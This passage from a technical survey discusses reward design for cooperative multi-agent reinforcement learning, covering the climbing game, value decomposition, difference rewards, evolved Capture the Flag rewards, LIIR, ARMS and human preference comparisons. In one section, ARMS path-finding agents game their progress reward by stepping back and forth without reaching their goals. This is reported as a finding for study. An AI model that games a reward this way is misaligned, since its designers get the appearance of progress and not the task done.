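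If every agent has this guarantee, the mixture of joint policies they played during training is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium.

The agents have to keep that mixture because the guarantee doesn't cover their final policies. When they follow the mixture, their actions depend on the states they have passed through, and they need a common random seed so that they all draw on the same training episodes.

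For a team, a bigger drawback is that the equilibrium may be bad. In the all-or-nothing game, if at least two agents choose 0, no agent can change the result alone, so the joint action is a Nash equilibrium. With ten agents, 1,014 of the 1,024 joint actions are Nash equilibria and only one of them gives any reward, so V-learning can meet its guarantee without ever finding the reward.

The same problem affects a stronger result that Song and colleagues proved for Markov potential games. These games include every team with a shared reward. Their algorithm finds an approximate Nash equilibrium with a number of samples proportional to the sum of the agents' action counts, which is 50 for ten agents with five actions each. This doesn't contradict Rubinstein's bound, because the games used to prove it lack a team's common interest. But an approximate equilibrium is still much easier to find than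 the best joint policy.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm, Q-FTRL, whose sample requirement also depends on the sum of the action counts rather than their product, and leaves open whether that requirement can be reduced to the known minimum. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) extends this kind of result to agents that prepare for the worst case among environments within a set distance of their simulator.

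Wang's bound avoids the exponential factor but grows faster in other quantities, so it isn't always lower than the older bound, which depends on the number of joint actions. Suppose ten agents with five actions each play for ten steps, each agent can earn up to 1 point per step, and the simulator's transition probabilities may be off by 0.1. If we ignore logarithmic factors and assume both results apply, Wang's bound is lower when an error of 1 point is acceptable, but the older bound is lower when the error must be below 0.1.

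### When influence stays local

In a road network, a traffic light affects nearby junctions long before it affects distant ones. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) uses this kind of structure in a model where each agent's next state depends on its own action, its current state and its neighbours' current states. The team's reward is the average of local rewards, each based on one agent's state and action.

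Influence then travels one link per step. Anything more than κ links away from an agent needs at least κ + 1 steps to affect that agent's reward, and by then discounting has shrunk the effect. Qu and colleagues proved that ignoring everything beyond κ links changes an agent's estimated value by at most

c · ρ^(κ+1),

where c is a constant and ρ is no larger than the discount factor γ. Each agent can therefore learn values for its own neighbourhood only. In a row of 100 agents with two actions each, the whole team has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ joint actions. If κ is 2, a neighbourhood contains at most five agents and 32 joint actions, though the table must also cover their local states.

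The guarantee can be weak. If γ is 0.9 and nothing else limits how influence spreads, ignoring agents more than two links away could change the estimate by 0.9³, or 73% of the largest possible value. Getting below 10% requires κ = 21, which means a neighbourhood of up to 43 agents and almost 9 trillion joint actions. The method is more practical when local effects die out quickly. If ρ is 0.45, for instance, the factor at κ = 2 is 0.45³, or 0.09.

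Qu and colleagues also guarantee only that their algorithm approaches a policy that small changes cannot improve, which may not be the best policy. Their proof assumes that the agents keep visiting every local combination of states and actions. In a dense network, a neighbourhood can include nearly every agent, so the exponential growth returns. The all-or-nothing reward has the same problem because it depends on all the agents at once.

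Diminishing returns are another useful structure. If several robots search a building, each extra robot usually adds less than the one before. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) optimises the agents one after another for such rewards, each taking the earlier agents' policies into account. This guarantees the team a fraction of the best possible return, at most one half, minus a sampling error. In the all-or-nothing game, only the last of the ten agents adds any reward, so training them one at a time would give the earlier agents no reason to choose 1.

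## How the three difficulties combine

Most team tasks combine unclear credit, changing partners and many joint actions. The climbing game, from Claus and Boutilier's *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998), has only two players and nine possible results, but it shows how these problems reinforce one another. The players choose A, B or C at the same moment, and each receives the number of points shown in the table for their pair of choices.

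| | Column player: A | Column player: B | Column player: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row player: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row player: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The players have no conflict of interest, and both do best if both choose A.

### Climbing to the wrong peak

Suppose two independent learners start by choosing at random. The row player averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 points for A, −5.67 for B and 1.67 for C. The column player averages −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both therefore learn to play C, which earns them 5 points.

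Once the column player mostly plays C, the row player can get 6 by switching to B. The column player can then get 7 by switching to B as well. After that, neither player gains by switching alone. Claus and Boutilier's learners followed this path from 5 to 6 to 7 and stayed at 7.

The row player's average payoffs change along the way:

| Column player's behaviour | A | B | C | Row player's best reply |
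|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | C |
| Always C | 0 | 6 | 5 | B |
| Always B | −30 | 7 | 0 | B |

Credit assignment is difficult because the row player can get 11, −30 or 0 for choosing A, so the average of −6.33 depends as much on the column player's choices as on A. The problem is also non-stationary, since B's value rises from −5.67 to 7 although the payoffs never change. Finding the best joint action is difficult too, because the players get 11 only if they both pick A in the same round.

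Once both players have settled on B, exploration doesn't easily get them to switch to A. Suppose each explores 10% of the time by picking one of the three actions at random. They both play A in only one round in 900. When the row player tries A, the column player is almost always playing B, so A averages −27.6 points, while B averages 5.7. If the column player never plays C, it would have to play A more than about 73% of the time before A became the row player's best reply. The column player has the same problem, so neither has a reason to switch to A until the other plays it often.

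*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the term *relative overgeneralisation* for when agents prefer an action that does tolerably well with any partner over one that does best with the right partner.

Modern algorithms often fail in the same way. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, trained nine of them on a 25-round version of the game. A pair that always plays A earns 275 points, and a pair that always plays B earns 175. Four algorithms, including IPPO and MAPPO, scored 175 in all five runs. Some pairs trained with other algorithms found the best joint action, but not reliably. Independent Q-learning had the highest average, 195, but its results varied widely. QMIX averaged 175, and its reported spread fits one run at 275, two at 175 and two at 125.

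### What the designer would have to know

A designer could give each player a bonus for choosing A. Against a random partner, A is 8 points worse than C for the row player and 10 points worse for the column player, so a bonus of just over 10 makes both players prefer A from the start. A bonus of just over 8 can be enough if the row player switches to A first and the column player then adapts. Once both play A, the designer can remove the bonus, because a player who switched away from A alone would get 0 or −30 instead of 11.

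The size of the bonus depends on when the players receive it:

| Partner's behaviour | Bonus the row player needs | Bonus the column player needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | More than 8 | More than 10 |
| Always C | More than 6 | More than 5 |
| Always B | More than 37 | More than 37 |

A bonus of 11 would work at the start but have no effect on a pair that had already settled on B. A designer who tested it on such a pair might conclude that rewarding A was a mistake.

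The designer also has to know that A is the right action. A bonus of 12 for B would work just as well to make both players choose B, and they would earn 7 points instead of 11. The agents' average scores are misleading here, since they are highest for C at first and for B later. The highest recorded score is a better guide, and two players choosing at random will get 11 about once in nine rounds. But if ten players had three actions each and only one joint action gave the top score, players choosing at random would find it about once in 59,049 rounds.

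The pair could still end up at 7 if the penalties were removed. With each −30 changed to 0, the row player's average rewards against a random partner would be 3.67 for A, 4.33 for B and 1.67 for C. The row player would choose B, and the column player's best reply to B is B. Potential-based shaping can't help either, because the game lasts one step.

### Trading one difficulty for another

A central learner that picks both players' actions avoids two of the problems, because it has no partner whose behaviour changes and doesn't need to divide the credit. It only has to compare nine payoffs and choose the highest, 11. But with ten players it would have to compare 59,049 joint actions, while ten independent learners would need only 30 action values in total. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests a version of the climbing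 game with more agents. There were too many joint actions for the joint-action network to learn the correct values in the time allowed.

*CURO* (2022) describes the same trade-off between two earlier remedies for relative overgeneralisation. One models joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents. The other trains agents independently, so it can't represent complex interactions explicitly and may not converge.

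A central critic can learn all nine payoffs while each agent keeps its own policy. However, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, if the critics are accurate and use the agents' histories, a central critic gives each policy the same expected update as a separate critic would. The central critic correctly values a joint choice of A at 11, but the row player's update still averages over the column player's choices, so 11, −30 and 0 become −6.33 again.

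Lyu and colleagues also ran the game 50 times with each method. Agents with either kind of critic settled on C, for 5 points, while a central controller always reached 11. Claus and Boutilier had reported a similar result in 1998 with agents that observed their partner's actions and learned the value of every joint action. These agents weighted the values by how often their partner had played each action, so they did little better than independent learners.

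Value decomposition is a compromise in which each agent has its own action values but the learner trains them together. However, QMIX's monotonicity condition requires each agent to have a single ranking of its actions in a given state, whatever the other agents do. In the climbing game, the row player does better with A than with B if the column player chooses A, and worse if the column player chooses B. No single ranking fits both cases, so QMIX cannot represent the payoffs.

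*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the effect in a similar game. The best joint action gives a reward of 12, but if only one of the two agents chooses its part, the reward is −12. Every other joint action gives 0. QMIX estimated the value of the best joint action as −12 and chose a joint action worth 0 instead. Without QMIX's restriction, and with agents that explored while mostly choosing the actions they estimated to be best, the learner recovered all nine rewards correctly. The reward was the same in both cases, so the failure came from the learner.

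The proof covers games with one state and assumes that the network can fit the payoffs exactly. In practice, the network can do this only if the agents have tried the good joint action, which becomes harder as the team grows.

Another approach is to make agents optimistic about their teammates. In *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022) had each agent value its actions as if its partners would choose the best actions to go with them. In the climbing game, whatever the partner is currently doing, A is then worth 11, B is worth 7, and C is worth 5 to the row player and 6 to the column player. Their agents learned to play A without any change to the reward. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) also reports that a learner with an optimistic update reached the best result, while the same learner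 without it settled on a worse one.

The number of joint actions is again the obstacle. To find the best match for one action, an agent with nine partners and three actions each has to compare 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. Christianos and colleagues built a version that needs less computation because it considers agents in pairs. It solved the two-player game but not a three-player version, probably because no pair of players determines the reward there. They tested larger teams only on tasks where the rewards gave agents some guidance along the way.

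Optimism can also fail when two joint actions are equally good. In one test game, two joint actions each earn 10 points, but combining half of one with half of the other loses 100. With an optimistic version of Q-learning, the agents sometimes chose halves of different joint actions. Pareto Actor-Critic avoided this mistake.

*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the learner adjust its own targets in rounds. After each round, the learner subtracts the value of the joint action it just settled on and raises any negative results to zero. In the climbing game, after a round that ended at 7, this would leave 4 points for a joint choice of A and zero for every other joint action. The designer doesn't have to specify that A is the best choice, but the learner does need an accurate estimate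 of the reward for a joint choice of A.

Tao and colleagues tested this on random games in which only a few joint actions give a positive reward. With three agents and five actions each, 5 of the 125 joint actions gave one, and the method always found the best. With five agents and eight actions each, only 8 of the 32,768 joint actions did. The method still did better than its competitors, but the positive rewards were too rare to find reliably.

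They also trained eight predators to catch prey that took at least two of them to capture, with a penalty for attempting a capture alone. Every method did well without the penalty. As the penalty grew, the older methods learned not to attempt captures. A designer might add such a penalty to encourage teamwork, but with many learners it would have the opposite effect.

### Exact credit can be silent

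Difference rewards give exact credit by rewarding an agent for the change its action made to the team's result, but that credit can be zero nearly all the time. In the all-or-nothing game with ten agents, the team gets 1 point only if every agent chooses 1. If the default action is 0, an agent that chooses 1 receives a difference reward of 1 if the other nine agents all chose 1, and 0 otherwise. The other nine have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations, and only one of them makes the difference reward non-zero. Changing the default to 1 doesn't help, because an agent that chooses 0 would then receive −1 only in that same case.

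The zeros are correct because, in the other 511 cases, the agent could not have changed the result by itself. COMA makes a similar comparison, so its advantage is zero in those cases too.

*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* calls tasks *tightly coupled* if the team gets a reward only when at least a certain number of agents coordinate. How often the difference reward is zero depends on that number. If any five of the ten agents were enough, an agent's choice of 1 would matter whenever exactly four others had chosen 1. That happens in 126 of the 512 combinations of the other nine agents' choices, or about a quarter.

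In the climbing game, the difference reward is rarely zero, but it doesn't help either. If the default action is C, the row player's average difference rewards against a random partner are −8 for A, −7.33 for B and 0 for C. Each is the original average minus the same 1.67, so the row player still prefers C. The difference reward correctly measures what A contributes given the partner's current behaviour, but to reach the payoff of 11, the player needs to know what A would contribute if the partner changed too.

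### Does the conclusion follow?

Su and colleagues conclude that hand-designed rewards cannot scale because of unclear credit assignment, non-stationarity and exponential complexity. All three problems are real, but not all of them limit the person designing the rewards.

A single team reward contains limited information about each agent's contribution, whoever writes it. Designers can add more by rewarding agents separately, as OpenAI's researchers did for Dota 2. Su and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to attribute results to individual agents when objectives are written in language. Unclear credit is therefore a reason to give agents more detailed feedback, which a person or a language model might write.

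**Non-stationarity.** The payoffs in the climbing game describe the task correctly throughout training, but a bonus can go out of date. For example, once the players have settled on B, the bonus needed rises from about 10 to 37. A plausible advantage of a language model is that it could revise bonuses more often than a person would have time to, but Su and colleagues warn that frequent changes may destabilise learning.

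The number of joint actions to search grows exponentially with the size of the team, and a larger team also has more ways to exploit a badly written reward. The reward can stay short, since "12 points for choosing A" is the same length for ten players as for two, but it is hard to find out that A is the right choice.

The argument therefore also depends on language models being able to supply something human designers lack, and it is hard to see what that would be in the climbing game. "Work together to score as many points as possible" describes the objective perfectly, but the payoffs already define that objective. To turn the sentence into a useful bonus, a model would have to discover that A is the right action. A person could read the payoff table as well as the model could if it is in the program's code, and both would have to learn from trials if it is hidden.

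A model may help more in a task like cooking, where it has already learned facts such as that soup needs a dish. It could write down many such facts quickly, which matters because people's time limits reward design. A better designer could ease the limits in the right-hand column below. Those in the middle column would remain unless the agents received different information or used a different learning algorithm.

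| Difficulty | Limits on any reward | Limits on a human designer |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear credit | One number for the team says little about each agent, and exact individual credit may usually be zero | Knowing which events to reward, and which agents to pay for them |
| Non-stationarity | The best action depends on what partners currently do | Noticing that a bonus has gone out of date and having time to retune it |
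| Joint actions | Agents may have to try a rare combination before any reward reveals it | Knowing the right combination, checking for loopholes and retuning for each team size |

Su and colleagues make a similar distinction in their proposed scaling experiment, which would measure design work in lines of code, adjustable parameters and hours per additional agent. They accept that if both kinds of reward scale equally badly, the engineering benefit "may be illusory".

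A replacement for hand-designed rewards would have to pass a test on each count:

- **Credit.** Its individual rewards should help agents learn faster than a shared reward does, without setting teammates against each other. The comparison should include estimated difference rewards, since *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) reports successful uses of difference rewards in congestion problems, network security and sensor networks.
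- **Changing partners.** Teams whose rewards are revised during training should end up doing better on the original task than teams with a fixed hand-written reward. A third group should have a person revise the reward on the same schedule, to separate the benefit of the model from the benefit of revising at all.
- **Joint actions.** The method should help agents find good combinations that neither the prompt nor the program's code gives away, including in tasks where a failed attempt at coordination costs points. It should also be compared with better learners that use the plain task reward, since optimistic learners can already solve the climbing game.
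- **Human effort.** The total work should grow more slowly with team size than it does for a hand-written reward with a fixed structure. That total has to include writing prompts, checking the generated code and running the training attempts that are thrown away.

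## Rewards learned from outcomes and from people

People often find it easier to recognise a good result than to decide what every step towards it is worth. In several methods, the designer therefore supplies only a judgement of the result, such as a win or a preference for one recording over another, and a program works out the detailed reward that the agents train on.

### Evolving rewards for Capture the Flag

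In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can "tag" opponents to send them back to their base. Each agent sees only the pixels on its own screen and makes 4,500 decisions per game.

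The game registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag, being tagged, or a teammate's capture. Each agent has its own table w of rewards for these events, and training works on two levels. On the inner level, the agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise

Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ),

where ρₜ is the event at time t. On the outer level, an evolutionary process changes w to make the agent's team more likely to win:

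1. Thirty agents learn at the same time, in teams drawn from the whole population.
2. The results give each agent an Elo rating, as in chess. A team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings.
3. Now and then, the program uses the ratings of two agents to estimate how often two copies of one would beat two copies of the other. The threshold is a win probability of 70%, which corresponds to a gap of about 74 rating points per agent.
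4. An agent that has fallen too far behind copies the better agent's network, reward table and training settings. Each copied value then has a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%.
5. The agent plays 1,000 games before it can change again.

Only winning determines which reward tables are kept. An agent whose table gives a large reward for tagging can earn a high return under that table, but the return plays no part in the selection. The ratings also deal with some of the structural credit problem. If an agent plays with many different partners, its rating can't be due to just one of them, although adding up ratings will misjudge two agents that play well only as a pair.

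The rewards changed as the agents improved. Early in training, picking up the opponents' flag had a large weight. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for a capture by the opponents doubled. A designer would have had to make such adjustments by hand to keep the rewards suited to agents that were learning together.

DeepMind (2019), which built the agents, plotted their ratings over 450,000 games. The full agent passed strong human players after about 180,000 games and reached a rating of nearly 1,600. Agents trained against themselves with Quake's standard points stayed below strong human players. Those rewarded only for winning stayed near 500, the rating of an agent that acts at random.

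These agents differ in more than their rewards, so an *ablation*, which adds or removes one component at a time, is more informative. Jaderberg and colleagues gave pairs of agents a side task that had no opponents and that none of them had trained on, and counted the flags they collected.

| Agents | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Trained against themselves, standard points | 9 |
| Trained in a population, standard points | 14 |
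| Trained in a population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| The same, with a memory that works at two speeds (the full agent) | 37 |

Evolved rewards account for the rise from 14 to 23, and the new memory accounts for a larger rise from 23 to 37. The hand-written baseline was also not very demanding. It used Quake's standard points, which include 6 for a capture, 5 for a teammate's capture and 1 for picking up the flag, with no penalties. The ablation therefore compares evolved rewards with the game's own scoring, whereas OpenAI's Dota 2 team wrote its rewards specifically for training.

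People also helped design the evolved rewards by choosing the 13 events and the sign of each starting weight, so every agent began with a reward for capturing flags and a penalty for being tagged. Evolution then found the sizes of the weights, using about two billion steps of experience per agent.

### Learning a reward for each agent by gradient

Evolution has to try out each change to a reward table in many games. Du, Han and colleagues (2019), in *LIIR*, calculated instead which way to change the reward. Their agents share a team reward r, and each agent i trains on

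rᵢ = r + λ rᵢⁱⁿ(η),

where rᵢⁱⁿ is a learned *intrinsic reward* for that agent, λ sets its weight, and η stands for the adjustable parameters of the intrinsic rewards. The outer level changes η to raise the team's return J from the original reward. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) had used the same idea for single agents, and it improved learning in all 15 Atari games tried.

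Mai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity*, write out the calculation for a later method of this type. For one agent, it is

dJ/dη = (dJ/dθ′ᵢ) · (dθ′ᵢ/dη),

where θ′ᵢ is the agent's policy after its next training step. The second factor measures how a change in the intrinsic reward would alter the policy. The first measures how that altered policy would affect the team's return.

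Suppose that raising a cook's onion bonus by one point would increase the probability that the cook places an onion after the next update by 0.02, and that each extra 0.01 of probability adds 0.3 points to the team's return. Raising the bonus by one point would then add 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 points to the return, so the program raises it. Raising a bonus for dropping dishes would lower the return, so the program would reduce that bonus.

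This gives each agent a separate reward without a designer dividing the credit. But the program has to estimate the first factor from the team's return, which includes noise from every teammate. The calculation also covers only the next update, so it can miss a bonus whose benefit comes much later.

Other researchers have since tried to make the learned rewards more reliable. *AIIR-MIX* (2023) adds an attention mechanism and uses a neural network instead of a plain sum to combine team and intrinsic rewards. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) brings human expertise back into the learned rewards.

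When Mai and colleagues retested LIIR on six StarCraft maps, it did poorly on all of them, while MAPPO with the plain team reward was fairly stable and scored well. LIIR was competitive in the easiest of three football exercises. The researchers were testing a rival method and may have tuned their own more carefully, but they also offer a plausible explanation, which is that learned rewards without constraints make training unstable, especially if the team reward is already frequent. (In StarCraft it is, because designers pay the team for damage as well as for winning.)

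Their own method pushes the agents' intrinsic rewards towards a fixed list of unequal values, drawn at random before training and 80% negative, so the agents receive clearly different rewards from the start. Performance fell without this constraint. In a small Pac-Man game, four agents started near the entrances to four rooms, and one room held more dots than a single agent could eat in time. Two of the agents trained with the new method learned to share that room. Agents trained with an older method, which rewards them for being easy to tell apart, went to one room each and collected less.

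### Learning a dense reward from a ranking

Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, turn a rare reward into a frequent one by ranking what the agents did. ARMS, short for Automatic Reward-shaping in Multi-agent Systems, extends a single-agent method from 2021 and repeats these steps:

1. The agents train for a while on the current learned reward with an ordinary algorithm, such as IPPO or MAPPO. The program stores segments of their experience, each 16 steps long.
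2. It draws pairs of segments and checks, for each agent, which of the two earned more of the original reward.
3. It adjusts a neural network F(oᵢ, aᵢ), which gives a reward for each observation and action of agent i, so that the better segment gets the higher total.

If F(τ) is the discounted total for segment τ, the model's probability that τ is better than τ′ is

e^F(τ) / (e^F(τ) + e^F(τ′)).

With totals of 1 and 0.5, this probability is 0.62. If the first segment did earn more, training widens the gap between the two totals. The learned reward replaces the original one, and all agents share the network F.

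In the theory behind ARMS, Abboud and Gal prove that the Nash equilibria don't change when each agent's reward is replaced with one that ranks all possible trajectories in the same order. As in Devlin and Kudenko's proof for shaping, they fix the policies of all agents but one and show that the remaining agent's best responses stay the same. If nothing in that agent's problem is random, each way of acting leads to one trajectory, and the best trajectory is the same under both rewards.

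The proof requires deterministic dynamics, and in effect the other agents must not randomise either. The climbing game shows why. If the payoff for both players choosing A rises from 11 to 100, the order of the results stays the same, and "both A" and "both B" are still equilibria. But against a partner who chooses at random, the row player's average for A rises from −6.33 to 23.33, which makes A the best action instead of the worst. A also becomes the column player's best action, having previously ranked above only B, so both players would start with A and get the best result. Potential-based shaping could not have made this change in a one-step game. However, a ranking does not determine whether 11 should be replaced with 100 or with 7.1, and 7.1 would make A look even worse than before.

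The theorem also requires the two orders to agree exactly, including ties. If two pairs of cooks serve no soup, both earn zero, so their learned totals must be equal even if one pair filled the pot and the other stood still. This rules out a higher total for partial progress, although such credit is a large part of the appeal of a dense reward. The learned reward can give points for onions early on only if it subtracts those points later, as potential-based shaping does. In practice, ARMS fits the order approximately and compares short segments, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee its results.

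### ARMS on a crowded grid

Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on path-finding. Teams of 8, 16 or 32 agents moved around a 20 × 20 grid, 30% of which was obstacles. Whenever an agent reached its goal, it got a new one. A planning program marked a route for each agent, and the agent received a reward of 0.01 for each marked square it entered. To make this reward sparse, they gave each agent its accumulated amount only every 20 steps.

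They compared ARMS with the delayed reward alone and with a hand-designed potential based on distance to the goal. The table shows the marked-square reward that IPPO teams collected by the end of training, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Agents | Delay in steps | No shaping | Distance potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
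| 32 | 20 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |
| 16 | 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 16 | 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |

ARMS led by a wide margin in every row, and its lead over the potential was largest with 32 agents. With MAPPO, the advantage was clearest for 16 and 32 agents. ARMS had no advantage when the reward arrived at every step.

The distance potential was a weak baseline for hand-designed shaping. It used the Manhattan distance, which counts horizontal and vertical steps and ignores obstacles, so it could reward an agent for walking into a dead end. The planner had already found a route around the obstacles, and a potential based on the remaining length of that route would have been a fairer baseline.

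More seriously, the ARMS agents in these runs hardly ever reached their goals. With IPPO, a team of eight reached 0.002 goals per time step, or about one goal in every two episodes of 256 steps. The agents had learned to step back and forth, which still earned the marked-square reward about half the time. Like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent, they were exploiting a hand-written reward for progress, from which ARMS had learned its dense reward.

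The learned reward then helped to keep the agents there. Agents that step back and forth fill the memory with segments of the same behaviour, so the reward network learns little about anything else. The agents train on that reward, repeat the behaviour and produce more of the same segments. Collisions early in training make this worse by limiting what the agents experience, and Abboud and Gal suspect that sharing one policy network also makes it worse.

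Raising PPO's exploration coefficient from 0.023 to 0.35 weakened this loop by rewarding policies more for staying random. IPPO teams of eight then reached 0.034 goals per step, and teams of 32 went from 0.010 to 0.118, or nearly one goal per agent in each episode. MAPPO teams of eight barely improved, from 0.003 to 0.005. The final marked-square reward could be lower with more exploration, so choosing the coefficient by that reward might have meant keeping the worse value.

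Abboud and Gal report goals per step only for ARMS, so it is unclear whether agents trained without it reached more goals or fewer. They do compare collisions on 50 new maps after training with the higher setting. With 32 IPPO agents, there were 4.3 collisions per step with ARMS, 6.6 with the distance potential and 7.8 without shaping.

The experiment also avoided structural credit assignment, because each agent earned its own reward for its own route. The problem for ARMS was temporal: identifying which of an agent's recent steps had led to a delayed reward. Abboud and Gal describe a related method, from Bui and colleagues in 2025, that also turns outcomes into rankings but combines them with value decomposition.

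### Asking people to compare teams

A person who can't say how much reward to give for an onion may still be able to watch two recordings of a kitchen and pick the better one. A program can then fit a reward to these choices with the same formula that ARMS uses. Language models can also rank the recordings. Researchers have trained single agents this way for years. For teams, it matters a great deal which recordings people compare.

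Suppose people compare a recording of two expert cooks with one of two beginners. Everyone prefers the experts, but that preference doesn't show whether the soup depended on the cook with the onions, the cook with the dishes or both. A recording of one expert with one beginner helps to separate the two cooks' contributions. Replacing one expert with a beginner is a *unilateral deviation*, where one agent's behaviour changes and the others' stays the same. Difference rewards make a similar comparison in a simulator.

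Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that comparisons between equilibria are not enough to find an equilibrium in games where agents' rewards may differ. Their proof uses two small games in which the row player wants a high number and the column player wants a low one.

| | Game 1: a₁ | Game 1: a₂ | Game 2: a₁ | Game 2: a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
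| **b₁** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **b₂** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium is (a₁, b₁) in game 1 and (a₂, b₂) in game 2. Both results are worth 0.5 in both games, so no number of comparisons between them can show which game the players were in. Whatever policies a learner chooses, the players could gain a total of 0.5 or more by deviating in at least one of the games. Recordings of the other two results, where only one player has deviated, would show which game it was.

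Zhang and colleagues also proved that recordings are sufficient if they cover every unilateral deviation from an equilibrium. A one-step game with ten agents and five actions each has 9,765,625 joint actions, but only 40 of them differ from a given joint action in a single agent's choice. The requirement therefore avoids the exponential growth in joint actions, although longer games allow many more ways to deviate.

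For a team with one shared reward, the theory is less strict. Good data on the best joint policy can be enough for a cautious central learner, because any deviation from the team's best result only loses points. In practice, Zhang and colleagues found that unilateral deviations can matter for cooperative teams too. They trained teams in Overcooked on four sets of recordings of equal size:

| Recordings | Average return |
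|---|---|
| Equal parts experts, one expert with one weaker cook, two weaker cooks, random play | 238.9 |
| Half experts, a quarter one expert with one weaker cook, a quarter random play | 221.8 |
| Three quarters experts, a quarter random play | 35.3 |
| Experts only | 3.4 |

The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows, where replacing a quarter of the recordings with mixed pairs raised the return from 35.3 to 221.8, although results in both rows varied widely between runs. The failure with experts alone is easier to explain without game theory, since comparing two good performances gives little information about what makes either one good. In a task where two agents had to tell each other where to go, adding random play to the expert recordings was enough, and mixed pairs made no difference.

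A program simulated human preferences for these comparisons from the true returns, with some random errors. It made ten times as many comparisons as there were recordings, or 9,600 for Overcooked. At 30 seconds each, a person would need 80 hours to make that many, and the simpler environments used 40 times as many. People may also be careless or biased in ways that the simulation leaves out. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) develops theory for preference data that someone has corrupted. Its guarantees still depend on coverage, and the strongest coverage condition requires the data to vary in every direction that affects rewards or transitions.

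Even clean comparisons leave some credit unclear. Every complete delivery in Overcooked involves both cooking a soup and serving it, so a reward for either one ranks the recordings almost identically. The program may also learn to recognise experts by a habit unrelated to their success. Zhang and colleagues reduced sudden jumps in the learned reward and added a term that kept agents close to the recorded behaviour. Without that term, the average return in Overcooked was zero.

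The method also did worse in larger teams. In a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, trained teams of four scored −31.1 per agent, compared with −50.8 for random movement. With seven agents, the trained team scored −25.5, which was worse than the −23.6 for random movement. The researchers used their default settings for these tests, so more tuning might have helped.

### What demonstrations leave open

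People can also demonstrate a task, and *inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. Even with one agent, many rewards fit the demonstrations, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy equally good.

With several agents, a demonstration can say even less about the best result. Suppose two experts always choose B in the climbing game, and an observer who doesn't know the payoffs assumes that they are at an equilibrium. Then neither expert can gain by switching alone, which gives four inequalities:

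R(B, B) ≥ R(A, B), R(C, B), R(B, A) and R(B, C).

None of them involves R(A, A), which could be 11 or −100. If the observer instead assumes that the experts found the best joint action, R(A, A) can be no higher than R(B, B). That assumption is false in the climbing game, and a reward learned from it would train the agents to repeat the experts' mistake.

The observer also may not know which agent wants what. If one cook always fetches dishes for another, both may value the soup, or the first may only be rewarded for following instructions. The demonstrations would look the same, but the two explanations predict different behaviour when the second cook leaves. Observing the first cook with other partners would help distinguish these explanations, just as mixed pairs help with comparisons.

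### How the methods score

Each method deals with some of the difficulties better than others, and all of them leave people with something to supply.

| Method | Unclear credit | Changing partners | Many joint actions | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved rewards | Good, if agents' skills add up | Good: rewards change with the population, and wins decide | Untested beyond small teams; winning alone taught the agents nothing | Events, signs and a way to decide who won |
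| LIIR | Mixed: separate rewards, estimated from a noisy team return | Weak: unstable in a later test | Weak until the team finds some reward | A team reward |
| ARMS | Untested: each agent had its own reward | Mixed: policy and reward can lock together | Promising with 32 agents, if local decisions are enough | A reward that ranks behaviour correctly |
| Human comparisons | Good, if recordings vary one agent at a time | Weak if the recordings don't cover later behaviour | Mixed: fewer cases to cover in theory, but worse than random with seven agents | Thousands of comparisons |
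| Demonstrations | Weak: several explanations fit | Weak without varied partners | Weak: better results may never appear | Experts who already coordinate well |

In the all-or-nothing game, the methods that learn from outcomes get no useful signal until the team first succeeds. Every failure has the same return, so evolution has no better candidates to select, LIIR gets no gradient from the team's return, and ARMS ranks all failures equally. A person who already knew that 1 was the right choice could still prefer a failure in which nine of the ten agents chose it to one in which five did. A reward fitted to such preferences would work much like a bonus for each correct choice.

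## Reward functions written by language models

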